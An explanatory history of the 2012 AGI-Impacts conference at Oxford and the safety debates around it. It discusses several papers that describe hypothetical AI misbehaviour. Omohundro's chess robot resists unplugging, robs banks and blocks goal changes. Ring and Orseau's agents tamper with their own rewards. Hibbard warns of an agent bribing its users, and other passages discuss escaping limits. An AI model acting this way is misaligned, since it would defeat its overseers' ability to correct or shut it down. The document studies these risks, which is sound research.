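# The AGI-Impacts 2012 conference at Oxford and how AGI researchers engaged with safety

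## What was AGI-Impacts, and how did AGI researchers and Oxford's risk researchers come to share a conference?

AGI-Impacts was an academic conference on the risks and other consequences of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. The University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, organised it at St Anne's College on 10 and 11 December 2012 and announced it as the first conference on its subject. FHI also hosted AGI-12 there that week, the fifth annual conference of researchers trying to build such systems. The joint event was called Winter Intelligence. Most of the AGI-Impacts audience had come for AGI-12, so people working towards general AI spent two afternoons considering the possibility that achieving it would be catastrophic.

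### The builders and the worriers

AI research began in the 1950s with the hope of making machines that think as broadly as people do. This proved very hard, and most of the field turned to specialised systems, but a minority wanted to return to the original aim. *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller's (2014) editorial to the conference papers, summarised their view that the aim was a good one and that existing approaches were in principle enough to achieve it in the foreseeable future. These researchers called themselves the AGI community. Ben Goertzel, chairman of the AI company Novamente, founded their conference series, which had run every year since 2008, according to *Report on the Sixth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (Kühnberger, Rudolph and Wang, 2013). The series kept to a single track so that everyone heard every talk. The 2011 meeting, on Google's campus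 in California, drew more than 200 people, and by then the conference regularly included a workshop on the future of AGI.

FHI came to the subject from philosophy. Bostrom founded it in 2005 with money from the IT entrepreneur James Martin, and Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalled that its early work dealt largely with the ethics of human enhancement. AI became central to its work after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on threats to humanity's survival. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest, and the book became *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Sandberg also wrote that the institute liked to make the groups a problem concerned, including particular research fields, aware of it, which would have been a reason to want AGI researchers at the conference.

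The Singularity Institute, an American non-profit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, had a more specific programme. Its best-known thinker, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted "Friendly AI", a design that its makers could show in advance to be safe for people. The institute also had ties to the AGI community. In 2008 it and Novamente jointly paid to start OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI project. For a while Goertzel held the title of Director of Research at the institute, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. He described this history in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), an essay setting out his disagreement with the institute, which he wrote while still one of its advisers.

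### Agents, utility and explosions

An agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it observes. One standard way to describe its goals is a utility function U, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum over all outcomes of P(o|a) × U(o), where P(o|a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o. The formula doesn't limit what U can reward. For example, if a chess-playing agent's utility is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, people matter to its choices only where they affect its chance of winning.

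A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields. The usual account of how one might arise is an intelligence explosion, in which a machine good enough at designing machines builds a better one, which then builds a better one still. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that people would never need to invent anything else after the first "ultraintelligent machine", as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. A very fast explosion is called a "hard takeoff", and one that went wrong could be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

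Müller argued that with stakes that large, even a 3% chance would justify research, since nobody would stay on a plane with a 3% chance of crashing. The comparison supports doing research, which costs little, but it doesn't settle whether to stop building AGI, because stopping would also mean giving up whatever good AGI would do. Goertzel and the Singularity Institute's supporters disagreed on this question.

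### Goertzel against the "Scary Idea"

In October 2010 Goertzel published a blog post about his AI work, which drew many comments from readers influenced by the Singularity Institute. Some hoped that OpenCog would fail so that it would not kill everybody. One compared going ahead without complete certainty of safety to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel replied on 29 October and singled out a belief he called the Scary Idea, which held that progress to advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race".

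He did not deny the danger. He agreed with Bostrom that AGI was a potential existential risk, and he called the ethics of AGI a very important problem. What he rejected was "highly likely". Goertzel could find no systematic statement of the argument for it, so he put one together from what he had heard and read:

1. A mind picked at random from the space of all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
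2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a system with roughly human values may quickly drift into disregarding them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff from anything other than a provably friendly design would very probably produce a system with no respect for humanity's right to exist.

Goertzel found the first premise plausible but unproven, since great intelligence might bring a sense of connection to other minds. He argued against the second by pointing out that human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms, which suggested to him that they are robust. On the third, he thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before some system had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly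 gradual. He had no estimate for the fourth and expected experiments with early systems to provide one.

The reply about values is the weakest of these. Values survive change among humans, who have similar brains and upbringings, but that is little evidence about whether a programmer can get them into a machine. Goertzel wrote later in the essay that human values are nebulous and ever-shifting, and that nobody knows how to reduce "safety" to a precise goal. He meant this as an objection to provable safety, but it is equally a reason to expect a builder to get the goal wrong. He thought the best way to give an AGI human values was probably to let it interact with people in real life, and he conceded that this process does not readily allow guarantees or formal treatment.

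Goertzel's case against provable safety was stronger. A proof about a computer program holds in the physical world only under assumptions about physics, which physicists may revise. A proof that a system will pursue goal G is useless until someone can specify the right G. He also suspected that any system with high general intelligence and a realistic amount of computing power would be unpredictable to some degree. He knew of one possible path to a provably safe design, his own GOLEM, but judged it too computationally wasteful to build.

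He proposed ordinary science instead of proof. Researchers would build artificial toddlers, video game characters and household robots, study their ethical behaviour as well as their thinking, and work towards a theory. Humanity would then decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over other dangerous technology. He thought delay would also do harm, because people would die of diseases that AGI could have helped to cure.

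This plan works only if the early systems stay harmless long enough for their makers to learn from them. Goertzel anticipated this objection, writing that anyone who accepted the Scary Idea would say a toddler-level system might itself take off. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether recognisable, survivable warnings would precede a dangerous system, and in 2010 neither side had any data on that. The two sides also disagreed less than the tone suggests, since Goertzel conceded a "real risk" that somebody would take the early systems and hastily build a superhuman AGI that did harm of its own accord.

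Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate, replied in *Goertzel on Friendly AI* that he doubted one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. He thought it even less likely that a small, secretive team could constrain such a machine with a friendly design. But he did expect machine intelligence to speed up economic growth suddenly, and competition to produce future beings whose values differ from ours. In that sense, he thought a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI was likely. He saw little point in trying to prevent it soon, because he thought an attempt at world government was a greater risk, and he could accept descendants with different values, as our ancestors would have had to accept us.

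In a comment on Hanson's post, a reader who sided with the Singularity Institute disputed the hope that intelligence brings kindness. The reader argued that a pocket calculator keeps the problem it must solve separate from the machinery that solves it, and that the machinery can be enlarged indefinitely without changing the goal. A system might notice that its goals are arbitrary, but it would need a reason to change them, and its reasons come from its existing goals. This shows that a very intelligent and indifferent machine is possible, but not how likely AGI developers are to build one, which was Goertzel's question.

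Even some of the institute's readers sympathized with his complaint about the missing argument. *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, a forum post from November 2010, called for a proper treatment of questions such as how likely an intelligence explosion was compared with gradual, controllable development, and whether provably safe AGI was feasible. By January 2012 the two sides were talking in public. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) began with a list of points on which the institute's executive director and the founder of the AGI conferences agreed, including that humanity was on a risky course in general. A month later, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) took a middle position. They argued that no method was likely to guarantee friendliness, but that there were options besides throttling AGI research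 and plunging ahead blindly.

### The first Winter Intelligence conference, January 2011

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had meanwhile held its first conference devoted to AI, from 14 to 17 January 2011, at St Catherine's and Jesus Colleges. The institute's *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011* page described a meeting that bridged philosophy, cognitive science and machine intelligence, and the talks fit that description. Bryce Huebner spoke on whether groups can be intelligent, Garrett Jones on why intelligence seems to benefit a society more than the person who has it, and Jürgen Schmidhuber on what theoretical computer science might add to the study of creativity and consciousness.

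The session on the future of machine intelligence included both AI researchers and people worried about AI's risks. Matthew Blaschko and Ben Kuipers described the state of machine perception and learning, which led to a discussion of how much having a body helps or limits an AI. Moshe Looks of Google argued that very large data sets might give rise to a statistical kind of "intelligence" quite different from traditional ideas of AI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky then discussed the foresight that safe and beneficial AI would require. Sandberg added that Demis Hassabis spoke at the conference on behalf of the newly founded DeepMind, and that an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* circulated among participants.

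It was a small gathering. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) collected 35 questionnaires for *Machine Intelligence Survey* and reported a response rate of about 41%, which implies about 85 people. Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. The rest came from fields ranging from neuroscience to literature and business. Many technical people therefore attended, but philosophers had designed the event. The 2012 meeting brought in a whole research community with its own programme.

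### Oxford, December 2012

Müller credited the AGI community with the idea, writing in his acknowledgements that its members had "initiated this connection" and had shown openness to questions of security. Goertzel's conduct fits this account, though editors are often generous in acknowledgements. Goertzel (2012) advertised the two conferences as a pair to the AGI mailing list and promised "rigorous discussion" of risks, benefits and social effects at the second. Oxford may also have been an easier partner than the Singularity Institute would have been, since Goertzel had named Bostrom among the people who knew the Scary Idea well and did not accept it.

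Bostrom and Vincent Müller, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), were the academic organisers, with support from Stuart Armstrong, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg, while Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh ran the practical side. In FHI's call for papers, *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, they asked how best to predict the impact of intelligent and superintelligent machines, and which research directions to explore, de-emphasise or avoid. They asked what would make advanced AI both safe and predictable, and whether a rigorous study of control methods could lead to security protocols that people could implement. They also asked how the field, an academic subject without experiments, could stay scientifically rigorous. The Singularity Institute offered $1,000 for the best paper on AGI safety at either conference.

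The organisers received 39 submissions and accepted 11 of them, or 28%, after double-blind review.

The timetable in PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)* shows that AGI-Impacts overlapped with AGI-12, although advance notices had scheduled it afterwards. Goertzel opened AGI-12 on the morning of Saturday 8 December. Keynotes followed from Margaret Boden on creativity, the robot maker David Hanson on growing a friendly AGI, and Angelo Cangelosi on robots that learn as infants do. After lunch Bostrom spoke on "The Superintelligence Control Problem", so the AGI community heard the case for worry on the first day of its own conference. Most of the contributed papers dealt with the mathematics of ideal agents or with cognitive architectures, which are designs for combining functions such as perception, memory and reasoning in one system. The main programme also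 included two papers by Bill Hibbard, on unintended AI behaviour and on safe design.

AGI-Impacts ran on Monday and Tuesday afternoons. At 11 a.m. on Tuesday, Goertzel and Joscha Bach led a discussion on whether researchers with different approaches could agree on a common roadmap to AGI. The second session on AGI's risks began at 1:30 p.m.

Registration for AGI-12 included free admission to AGI-Impacts. Müller estimated that about 150 people attended the main AGI meeting and wrote that the vast majority also came to AGI-Impacts. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, their report on a poll of participants, Müller and Bostrom counted 111 people, only seven of whom were there for AGI-Impacts alone. Neither text explains the difference. On either figure, the audience at AGI-Impacts consisted overwhelmingly of people who had signed up to hear about building AGI. Their attendance shows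 they were willing to listen, but it is weak evidence of anything more, because entry was free and many of them were already staying in the college hosting the conference.

AGI-Impacts had two keynote speakers. Omohundro (2012), in *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, used a chess robot to argue that a system with a simplistic goal will tend to protect itself and acquire resources even if nobody built those drives into it. The other speaker, the computer security expert Bruce Schneier, came from outside this debate. He presented the thesis of his book *Liars and Outliers* (2012), that security has to mature into a wider discipline that depends on establishing and maintaining trust, which many parties, including states, undermine. Adam Ford also interviewed him at the conference for a video, *Privacy, Security, & the Future* (2013). Schneier's theme shifts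 attention from the design of a single machine to the people and institutions around it. Judging by Müller's summaries, none of the published papers took up that theme.

### The papers, the book and the end of the series

Nine texts from the conference appeared in 2014 in a special issue of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, which opened with Omohundro's keynote. Two papers dealt with predicting AI, five with giving machines safe goals or a morality, and one, by Sandberg, with the ethics of brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular brains. At least some AGI researchers contributed to the issue. Goertzel wrote one of the nine texts, and Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov, who had also presented technical work at AGI-12, wrote another.

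The conference had been about "impacts and risks", but risks so dominated the submissions that Müller dropped "impacts" from the issue's title. He also remarked that none of his authors used the word "singularity" for the future of AI, and concluded that it was "pretty much discredited in academic circles", with the philosopher David Chalmers as the notable exception. He thought the word had become associated with a techno-optimism that ignored the difficulties and dangers of AI. His authors had passed two rounds of review, so they are a poor sample for judging the word's standing among academics. The submissions are a better sample, and Müller counted only one with the word in its title or subtitle.

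Müller criticised his own side just as strongly. People who talk about making a superintelligence friendly, or about confining it, assume that it will be an agent with goals, rather like us, and he thought it might not be. He doubted whether rigorous work was possible yet on something so little known, and warned that such efforts could look "more like theological speculation than like science or analytic philosophy". He defended the papers modestly, arguing that cautious progress is better than none. He later edited *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a book that reprinted the conference papers with additional work.

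The two series soon separated. AGI-13 met in Beijing in the summer of 2013. FHI was busy with new projects and planned no Winter Intelligence conference for the following winter, though according to its reply in *2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available*, it expected to continue the series every two years. Sandberg's history of the institute mentions no third one. It does mention a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI at Oxford in September 2013, and FHI's part in the Future of Life Institute's AI conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017.

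FHI grew to around 40 staff before the pandemic. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which FHI was part of, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blamed a "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy and recalled that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant paid into FHI's account. Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, heard the same complaint from former staff, but also found that insiders had criticised FHI itself. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led its programme for young researchers, wrote in his resignation letter that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had handled the arrangements for AGI-Impacts, wrote that in his time the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being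 uncooperative".

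## Could an AGI be designed so that its goals stay safe?

Several papers at the two Oxford conferences dealt with how to give a machine a goal that stays safe to pursue once it is far more capable than its makers. In his keynote, Omohundro explained why this is hard even when the goal looks harmless.

### The chess robot

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), an extract from the written version of the keynote, gives the chess robot a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it, because it would then win no more games. If someone keeps trying, it has a reason to kill them, since nothing in its utility function counts against murder. Robbing banks and breaking into computers would also help, because the robot could use the money to buy chess books and tutoring, and could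 run its algorithms on the extra computers. It would resist a programmer who tried to make it play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess.

These are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with almost any final goal. Omohundro called them "drives", meaning tendencies that operate unless something explicitly contradicts them. He allowed for exceptions, such as a system that might accept a change to its goals to avoid being shut down, much as a criminal might agree to rehabilitation to stay out of prison.

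The argument applies only if the chess robot's model of the world includes plugs, roboticists and banks, and the robot gives weight to games far in the future. An ordinary chess program evaluates only board positions. But Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, expected military and economic pressure to push designers towards systems that weigh real-world outcomes. His example was Israel's Iron Dome missile defence, which must compare the harm an incoming rocket might do with the cost of two $50,000 interceptors. Economists have shown that making such trade-offs consistently amounts to maximising expected utility.

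No real system could do this perfectly. With S possible observations, A possible actions and N time steps, a straightforward calculation takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N operations, which is 10²¹ if all three are ten. Omohundro thought weaker systems would have the same drives but less ability to act on them. Soares and a co-author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later judged the case for these drives compelling but "primarily philosophical", and built formal models to support it.

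### Building up from proofs

Omohundro proposed developing safe AGI in stages, using mathematical proof at each stage. He compared this to building a stone arch, which needs a wooden form to support it until it is complete. Engineers would start with very limited systems and prove that each one runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources, shuts down reliably under specified conditions, and improves itself only in ways that keep these limits in place. Those systems would then help people model human values and prove that more powerful, less restricted successors are safe.

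Omohundro acknowledged, as Goertzel had, that such a proof may not hold for the physical machine. For example, a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory. Researchers had also recently shown that one virtual machine could extract a decryption key from another on the same computer, although the two were supposed to be separate. A system with a motive to escape its limits would look for gaps like these. He therefore wanted both a proof of the constraints and a utility function that gives the system no reason to break them.

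The early stages are plausible, because engineers can say exactly what "runs only on this hardware" means. The later stages are much harder. Omohundro conceded that defining safety constraints for uncontrolled settings would probably require intelligent systems, so his plan relies on the limited machines to help solve the hardest part. The plan also doesn't constrain people who ignore it. He warned that anyone with a powerful design could make it harmful by changing its utility function, and that safe systems would need more resources than harmful ones to keep up with them. He thought that catching harmful systems early would probably take pervasive surveillance, though he hoped AI could limit it to specific dangerous behaviour.

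### Agents that fool themselves

An agent can also score well by tampering with its own observations or reward, which researchers call self-delusion or wireheading. The AGI community had discussed this at AGI-11 in 2011, using variations on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement-learning agent. AIXI receives a reward with each observation and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across all computable environments that fit its experience. No computer could run AIXI, but researchers can reason precisely about what it would do.

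In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau gave four kinds of agent a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. The reinforcement learner uses the box to keep its reward at the maximum of 1. They argue that it does this once it assigns the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − r), if not sooner, where r is the reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds. An agent built to reach a goal feeds itself observations that count as success, and an agent rewarded for correct predictions feeds itself predictable ones. Only an agent rewarded for gaining knowledge avoids relying on the box, because invented data cannot teach it about the world.

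Even a machine that only seeks a fake reward may resist being unplugged. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reinforcement learner's best strategy was then the same as that of an agent whose sole aim is to survive, because a change to its code would end the supply of reward. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper from the Singularity Institute, set such machines aside, suggesting that they might never become superintelligent because an agent that does not model itself cannot protect or improve its own hardware. But Ring and Orseau's result concerns agents that do learn how their code can change.

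Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau concluded at AGI-11 that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for AGI because it is the least prone to self-delusion. Such an agent would not necessarily be safe for people, since it would have as much use for computers and energy as an agent built to win at chess. Daniel Dewey, also at AGI-11, argued that reinforcement learners would alter their environments to gain reward without doing what their designers intended. He proposed instead agents that learn which utility function to maximise.

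### Hibbard's two-stage agent

Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, built on this work in a paper for AGI-12. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced that the paper had won the institute's safety prize, which it called the Turing Prize, and welcomed Hibbard as a research associate.

Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, started with an agent that takes an action a at each step and receives an observation o. The history h contains all its actions and observations so far. Two equations define the value of a history and of an action:

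v(h) = u(h) + γ × max over a of v(ha)

v(ha) = sum over o of ρ(o|ha) × v(hao)

The value of a history is its utility u(h) plus γ times the value of the best next action, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value of an action is the average value of the histories that could follow, weighted by the probability ρ of each observation. The agent applies these two equations in turn to evaluate possible futures, then takes the action with the highest value.

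The agent needs a model of its environment to get those probabilities. AIXI combines all the programs that fit its history, which makes it uncomputable. Hibbard's agent picks the single program q with the highest value of P(h|q) × 4^(−|q|). Here P(h|q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in the history h, given the agent's actions, and |q| is its length in bits. The second factor favours short programs and keeps the total prior probability of all programs from exceeding 1.

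Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. A 10-bit program that looks up these values fits the history exactly, so it scores 1 × 4^(−10), or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. A 6-bit program that produces 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 gives the history a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. Its score is 0.128 × 4^(−6), or about 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 33 times higher even though it fits less well. If it were 9 bits long, it would score lower than the lookup program, because each extra bit divides the score by four.

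Hibbard's first proposition is that a computer can find the winning program in finite time. A lookup program of n bits always exists and scores 4^(−n). Any longer program scores less, even if it fits the history perfectly, so the computer needs to check only programs of up to n bits. There are 2,046 of them in the example. For a history long enough to describe the real world, there would be far more programs than any computer could check.

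Hibbard then defined utility on the modelled world instead of on observations. The agent assigns a utility to each history of the world's internal states that is consistent with its experience, then averages these utilities, weighted by each history's probability. A room-heating agent whose utility depends on a thermometer reading can do well by holding a match under the thermometer. If its utility depends on the room temperature that it infers from the readings and its own actions, the match gains it almost nothing. This protection depends on the model's accuracy. Hibbard replied in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

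The designer must still decide which states of the world deserve high utility. Hibbard accepted that people cannot accurately write down their values, and proposed that AI learn them statistically, as translation software learns a language from examples. But learning human values takes powerful AI, which is not safe until it has learned them, so he split the job between two agents.

The first agent only learns. It observes while many separate, safe, roughly human-level "surrogate" AIs talk with every person. After a period set by its designers, it reports a model of the world that includes each person's values.

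The second agent acts, using the model to judge possible futures. A modelled version of each person, with the values that person had at the start, explores a simulation of the future and rates it from 0 to 1. Hibbard rejected using ratings from people as they would be in the future, because the agent could then score well by making people easier to please. He also counted only people alive at the start, so that the agent would gain nothing by creating people who are easily satisfied.

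The agent applies a function to each rating before averaging them, which gives more weight to improvements for people who are badly off. With f(x) = x − x²/4, for example, raising one person's rating from 0.1 to 0.3 would add 0.18 to the sum, while raising another's from 0.7 to 0.9 would add only 0.12.

### How much the proofs cover

Hibbard's second proposition is that the learner reports its model accurately and takes no unintended actions. The history is complete before the learner computes the model, so its report cannot affect the data. The learner also makes no predictions about how people will use the report. The proof holds for the learner as a mathematical procedure but does not cover the physical computer that runs it. An accurately reported model could also still be wrong about people, because "accurately" means only that the learner reports the highest-scoring program.

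A larger gap is that Hibbard assumed the surrogates were safe. The learner can avoid acting only because these other AIs act for it. Anyone able to make them safe would already have solved a substantial part of the problem, though perhaps an easier part than controlling a superintelligence.

Neither proposition shows that the second agent is safe. Hibbard said he could not prove it would avoid all unintended behaviour, but he argued that it would not cause human extinction, because every sane person gives extinction almost the lowest possible value. His argument holds only if the modelled people respond as real people would and the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions. Even then, an agent maximising expected utility might accept a small risk of extinction for a large enough benefit. Hibbard acknowledged that the modelled people would be looking at a future instead of living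 in it, and that human values do not meet the mathematical conditions for a utility function.

Using people's original values also becomes a problem as people change and new people are born. Hibbard thought the agent should periodically relearn human values and update its list of people, but he saw risks in letting its utility function evolve. In his design, the agent would make these updates whether or not its current utility function favoured them. Omohundro's checkers argument implies that an agent that foresaw such an update might have a reason to prevent it.

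His other AGI-12 paper, *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, proposed looking for such problems before building anything, by running an AI design inside a simulated world and letting its designers explore the result with visualisations like those in Google Earth. The simulation is meant to show which future the agent expects to be best by its own utility function, so it need not predict the real future accurately. The agent would assign no utility to anything after the simulation ended, and nobody would look at the results before then, which should remove its motive to bribe the users. Hibbard did not claim to have fully resolved these issues, and thought the greatest risk was that users would modify the system to act in the real world for them.

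In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) compared his prize paper from AGI-12 with a new book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Russell proposed that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from human behaviour. Hibbard saw the close similarity to his own proposal as "a form of vindication" for his paper, which had been largely forgotten.

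Hibbard's second agent fits Russell's first and third principles well, but it is weaker on uncertainty. Russell wanted a machine to remain uncertain while it acts, because that gives it a reason to accept correction. Hibbard's agent starts acting only after the learner has chosen a single most probable model. That model can contain probabilities, but the agent has discarded the competing models. Hibbard acknowledged that the agent was not practically computable, that the paper had not cited existing research on inferring goals from behaviour, and that his weighting of people's ratings was "a hack".

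### Protecting the goal

In his AGI-Impacts paper, Roman Yampolskiy asked which utility functions people might want to give machines. According to *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, he was particularly concerned with preventing machines from finding simple but counterproductive ways to satisfy themselves. He surveyed the proposed defences and concluded that this problem, known as wireheading, was still unsolved for sufficiently capable self-improving machines. Hibbard had proved that certain agents would not choose to modify themselves, but only under assumptions that a real machine might not meet.

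Goertzel's paper described GOLEM, the Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture, which he had mentioned in his 2010 essay. It is a framework that engineers could put around many kinds of AI. Its main parts are:

- The GoalEvaluator rates how well a possible future fulfils the system's goal.
- The HistoricalRepository stores records of the system's past states, actions and surroundings.
- The operating program controls what the system does now.
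- The Predictor estimates how likely a program is to lead to a particular future.
- The Tester checks a proposed Predictor by measuring how well it would have predicted events in the HistoricalRepository.
- The Searcher looks for better programs.
- The MetaProgram uses the Searcher to find better versions of the replaceable parts, and installs them.

To improve itself, the system searches for new operating programs, predicts what would happen if each took over, and rates those futures against the goal. The MetaProgram installs the program with the best expected result. The Searcher and Predictor can improve too, so the system's intelligence could grow greatly while its test for a good future stays the same. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), a later account of the design, calls preserving the initial goals through radical improvement "steadfastness".

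Goertzel's informal argument for steadfastness depends on several conditions. The GoalEvaluator must rate futures correctly, and the goal must include preserving the architecture. The Predictor must be good enough to recognise changes that would undermine the goal. Nobody must be able to tamper with the hardware, and some parts of the architecture must stay fixed. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* listed the MetaProgram, the Tester, the GoalEvaluator and the structure of the HistoricalRepository as parts that could be held fixed.

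These conditions are hard to meet. The Tester judges a Predictor by past events, but a system that has just become much more intelligent may face situations unlike any in its records. Keeping the GoalEvaluator unchanged also preserves any mistake in it. If engineers instead let the goals change, the argument for steadfastness no longer applies. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), a paper on the successor to Goertzel's OpenCog, acknowledged that nobody understood well how goals would evolve in such a system. It offered only an intuition that they would tend towards compassion.

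Goertzel himself came to doubt that fixed parts would work. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he wrote that an AGI at or above human level would often find ways around them, and might persuade or bribe others to change them. He proposed giving the system "metagoals" about how its goals should change. One version relies on a theorem about contractions, which are processes that bring any two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion at each step. According to the theorem, repeating such a process always leads to a single stable point.

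Goertzel presented this as a semi-formal approach without absolute guarantees. A more basic limitation is that, in the theorem's standard form, the process reaches the same point wherever it starts. A system's goals would therefore become stable eventually, but they might not stay close to the good goals its makers gave it.

### Would a superintelligence have goals?

All these designs assume that a superintelligence would be an agent with goals, which Müller doubted. In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, he suggested that it might not be one because it might lack consciousness, desires or a body. Critics of AI had long argued that the technology was unlikely to develop full agency. Müller also asked whether anything could have real goals, as opposed to a technical utility function, without being able to feel pleasure and pain. If real goals require those feelings, he reasoned, an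 AI with goals would also deserve moral consideration.

The chess robot in Omohundro's example is dangerous whether or not it experiences anything, because it chooses actions by their effect on its number of wins and so has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. Müller's broader point is harder to answer. Hibbard cited a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that a utility function can represent any preferences that satisfy certain axioms, but the theorem does not show that an advanced AI would have such preferences.

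Developers have since used large language models to build some agents that can modify themselves. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) compared these with the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical system that changes itself when it can prove that the change will increase its expected utility. Practical systems use tests instead of proofs. Gödel Agent lets a language model rewrite its own logic, while SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine modify their source code and select improved versions by benchmark score.

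These systems count against the idea that advanced AI would not consist of agents. They support Müller's caution about goals more strongly. Hibbard and Goertzel had hoped that designers could inspect or protect a system's utility function, but selecting programs by test scores does not require one. A high score also does not show what an agent would pursue in a new situation. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* cautioned that better benchmark results do not by themselves establish safety, or improvement outside the conditions tested.

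## Can a machine be taught morality or reason its way to it, and what would we owe an emulated mind?

Hibbard and Goertzel tried to protect a goal that somebody had chosen or a machine had learned. Others at AGI-Impacts asked whether ethics could supply a safe goal to begin with. Engineers might program moral principles into a machine or teach it to find them, as the field of machine ethics aims to do. Alternatively, a sufficiently intelligent machine might work out the principles for itself.

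### Why machine ethics gives no guarantee

Brundage (2014), in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, argued that machine ethics may make good behaviour more likely in some situations but cannot guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limited computing power of any agent, and the complexity of the world. Other papers from the same period contain an example of each limitation.

Nobody has a moral theory that is safe to follow to the letter. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a machine that is programmed to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible and might alter their brains so that they want only what is easy to provide. More computing power would not help, because the machine would already be following its theory exactly.

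A machine with a sound moral theory may still be unable to apply it. In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) imagined choosing which 500 of 1,000 books to keep. A computer that compared a billion selections every second would need more than 10²⁸⁹ seconds to compare them all, far longer than the universe will last. Moral choices can involve as many combinations, so a machine has to take shortcuts, which can miss the option that matters. Stenseke's 2025 thesis, *How to build nice robots*, includes a study of how computing resources constrain ethical decisions.

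Kornai illustrated the world's complexity with freon, a refrigerant that turned out to damage the ozone layer. Its inventor could not have foreseen all the consequences of releasing it, however good his intentions.

Faster computers and better algorithms should ease the second of these limits, and better science should ease the third, but neither would establish which moral theory is right. This may be why Müller, in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, described the limitations Brundage found as rooted in ethics itself.

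"Cannot guarantee" is a modest conclusion, though, since parents and law schools can't guarantee good behaviour either. It is a stronger objection to people who wanted proof of safety, such as Yudkowsky, than to Goertzel, who did not expect proof. It also allows for limited uses. In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) thought machines were unlikely to achieve full moral competence but might be good enough for restricted areas of public morality.

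Brundage also argued that even if engineers solved machine ethics, this would not be enough to ensure good results for society. For example, Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that automation could move more and more wealth and power to the owners of AGIs, which could happen even if every machine behaved perfectly.

### Learning values from others

Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov wanted a machine to learn values from agents that already had good ones. They started from AIXI, the ideal reinforcement learner, which has a motive to seize control of whatever delivers its reward. In *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), they proposed using reward only to start the learning. People would reward the "infant" agent for a while. The agent would work out which states of the world the rewards pointed to, then pursue those states for their own sake. As its model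 of the world grew, it would learn to value more abstract states.

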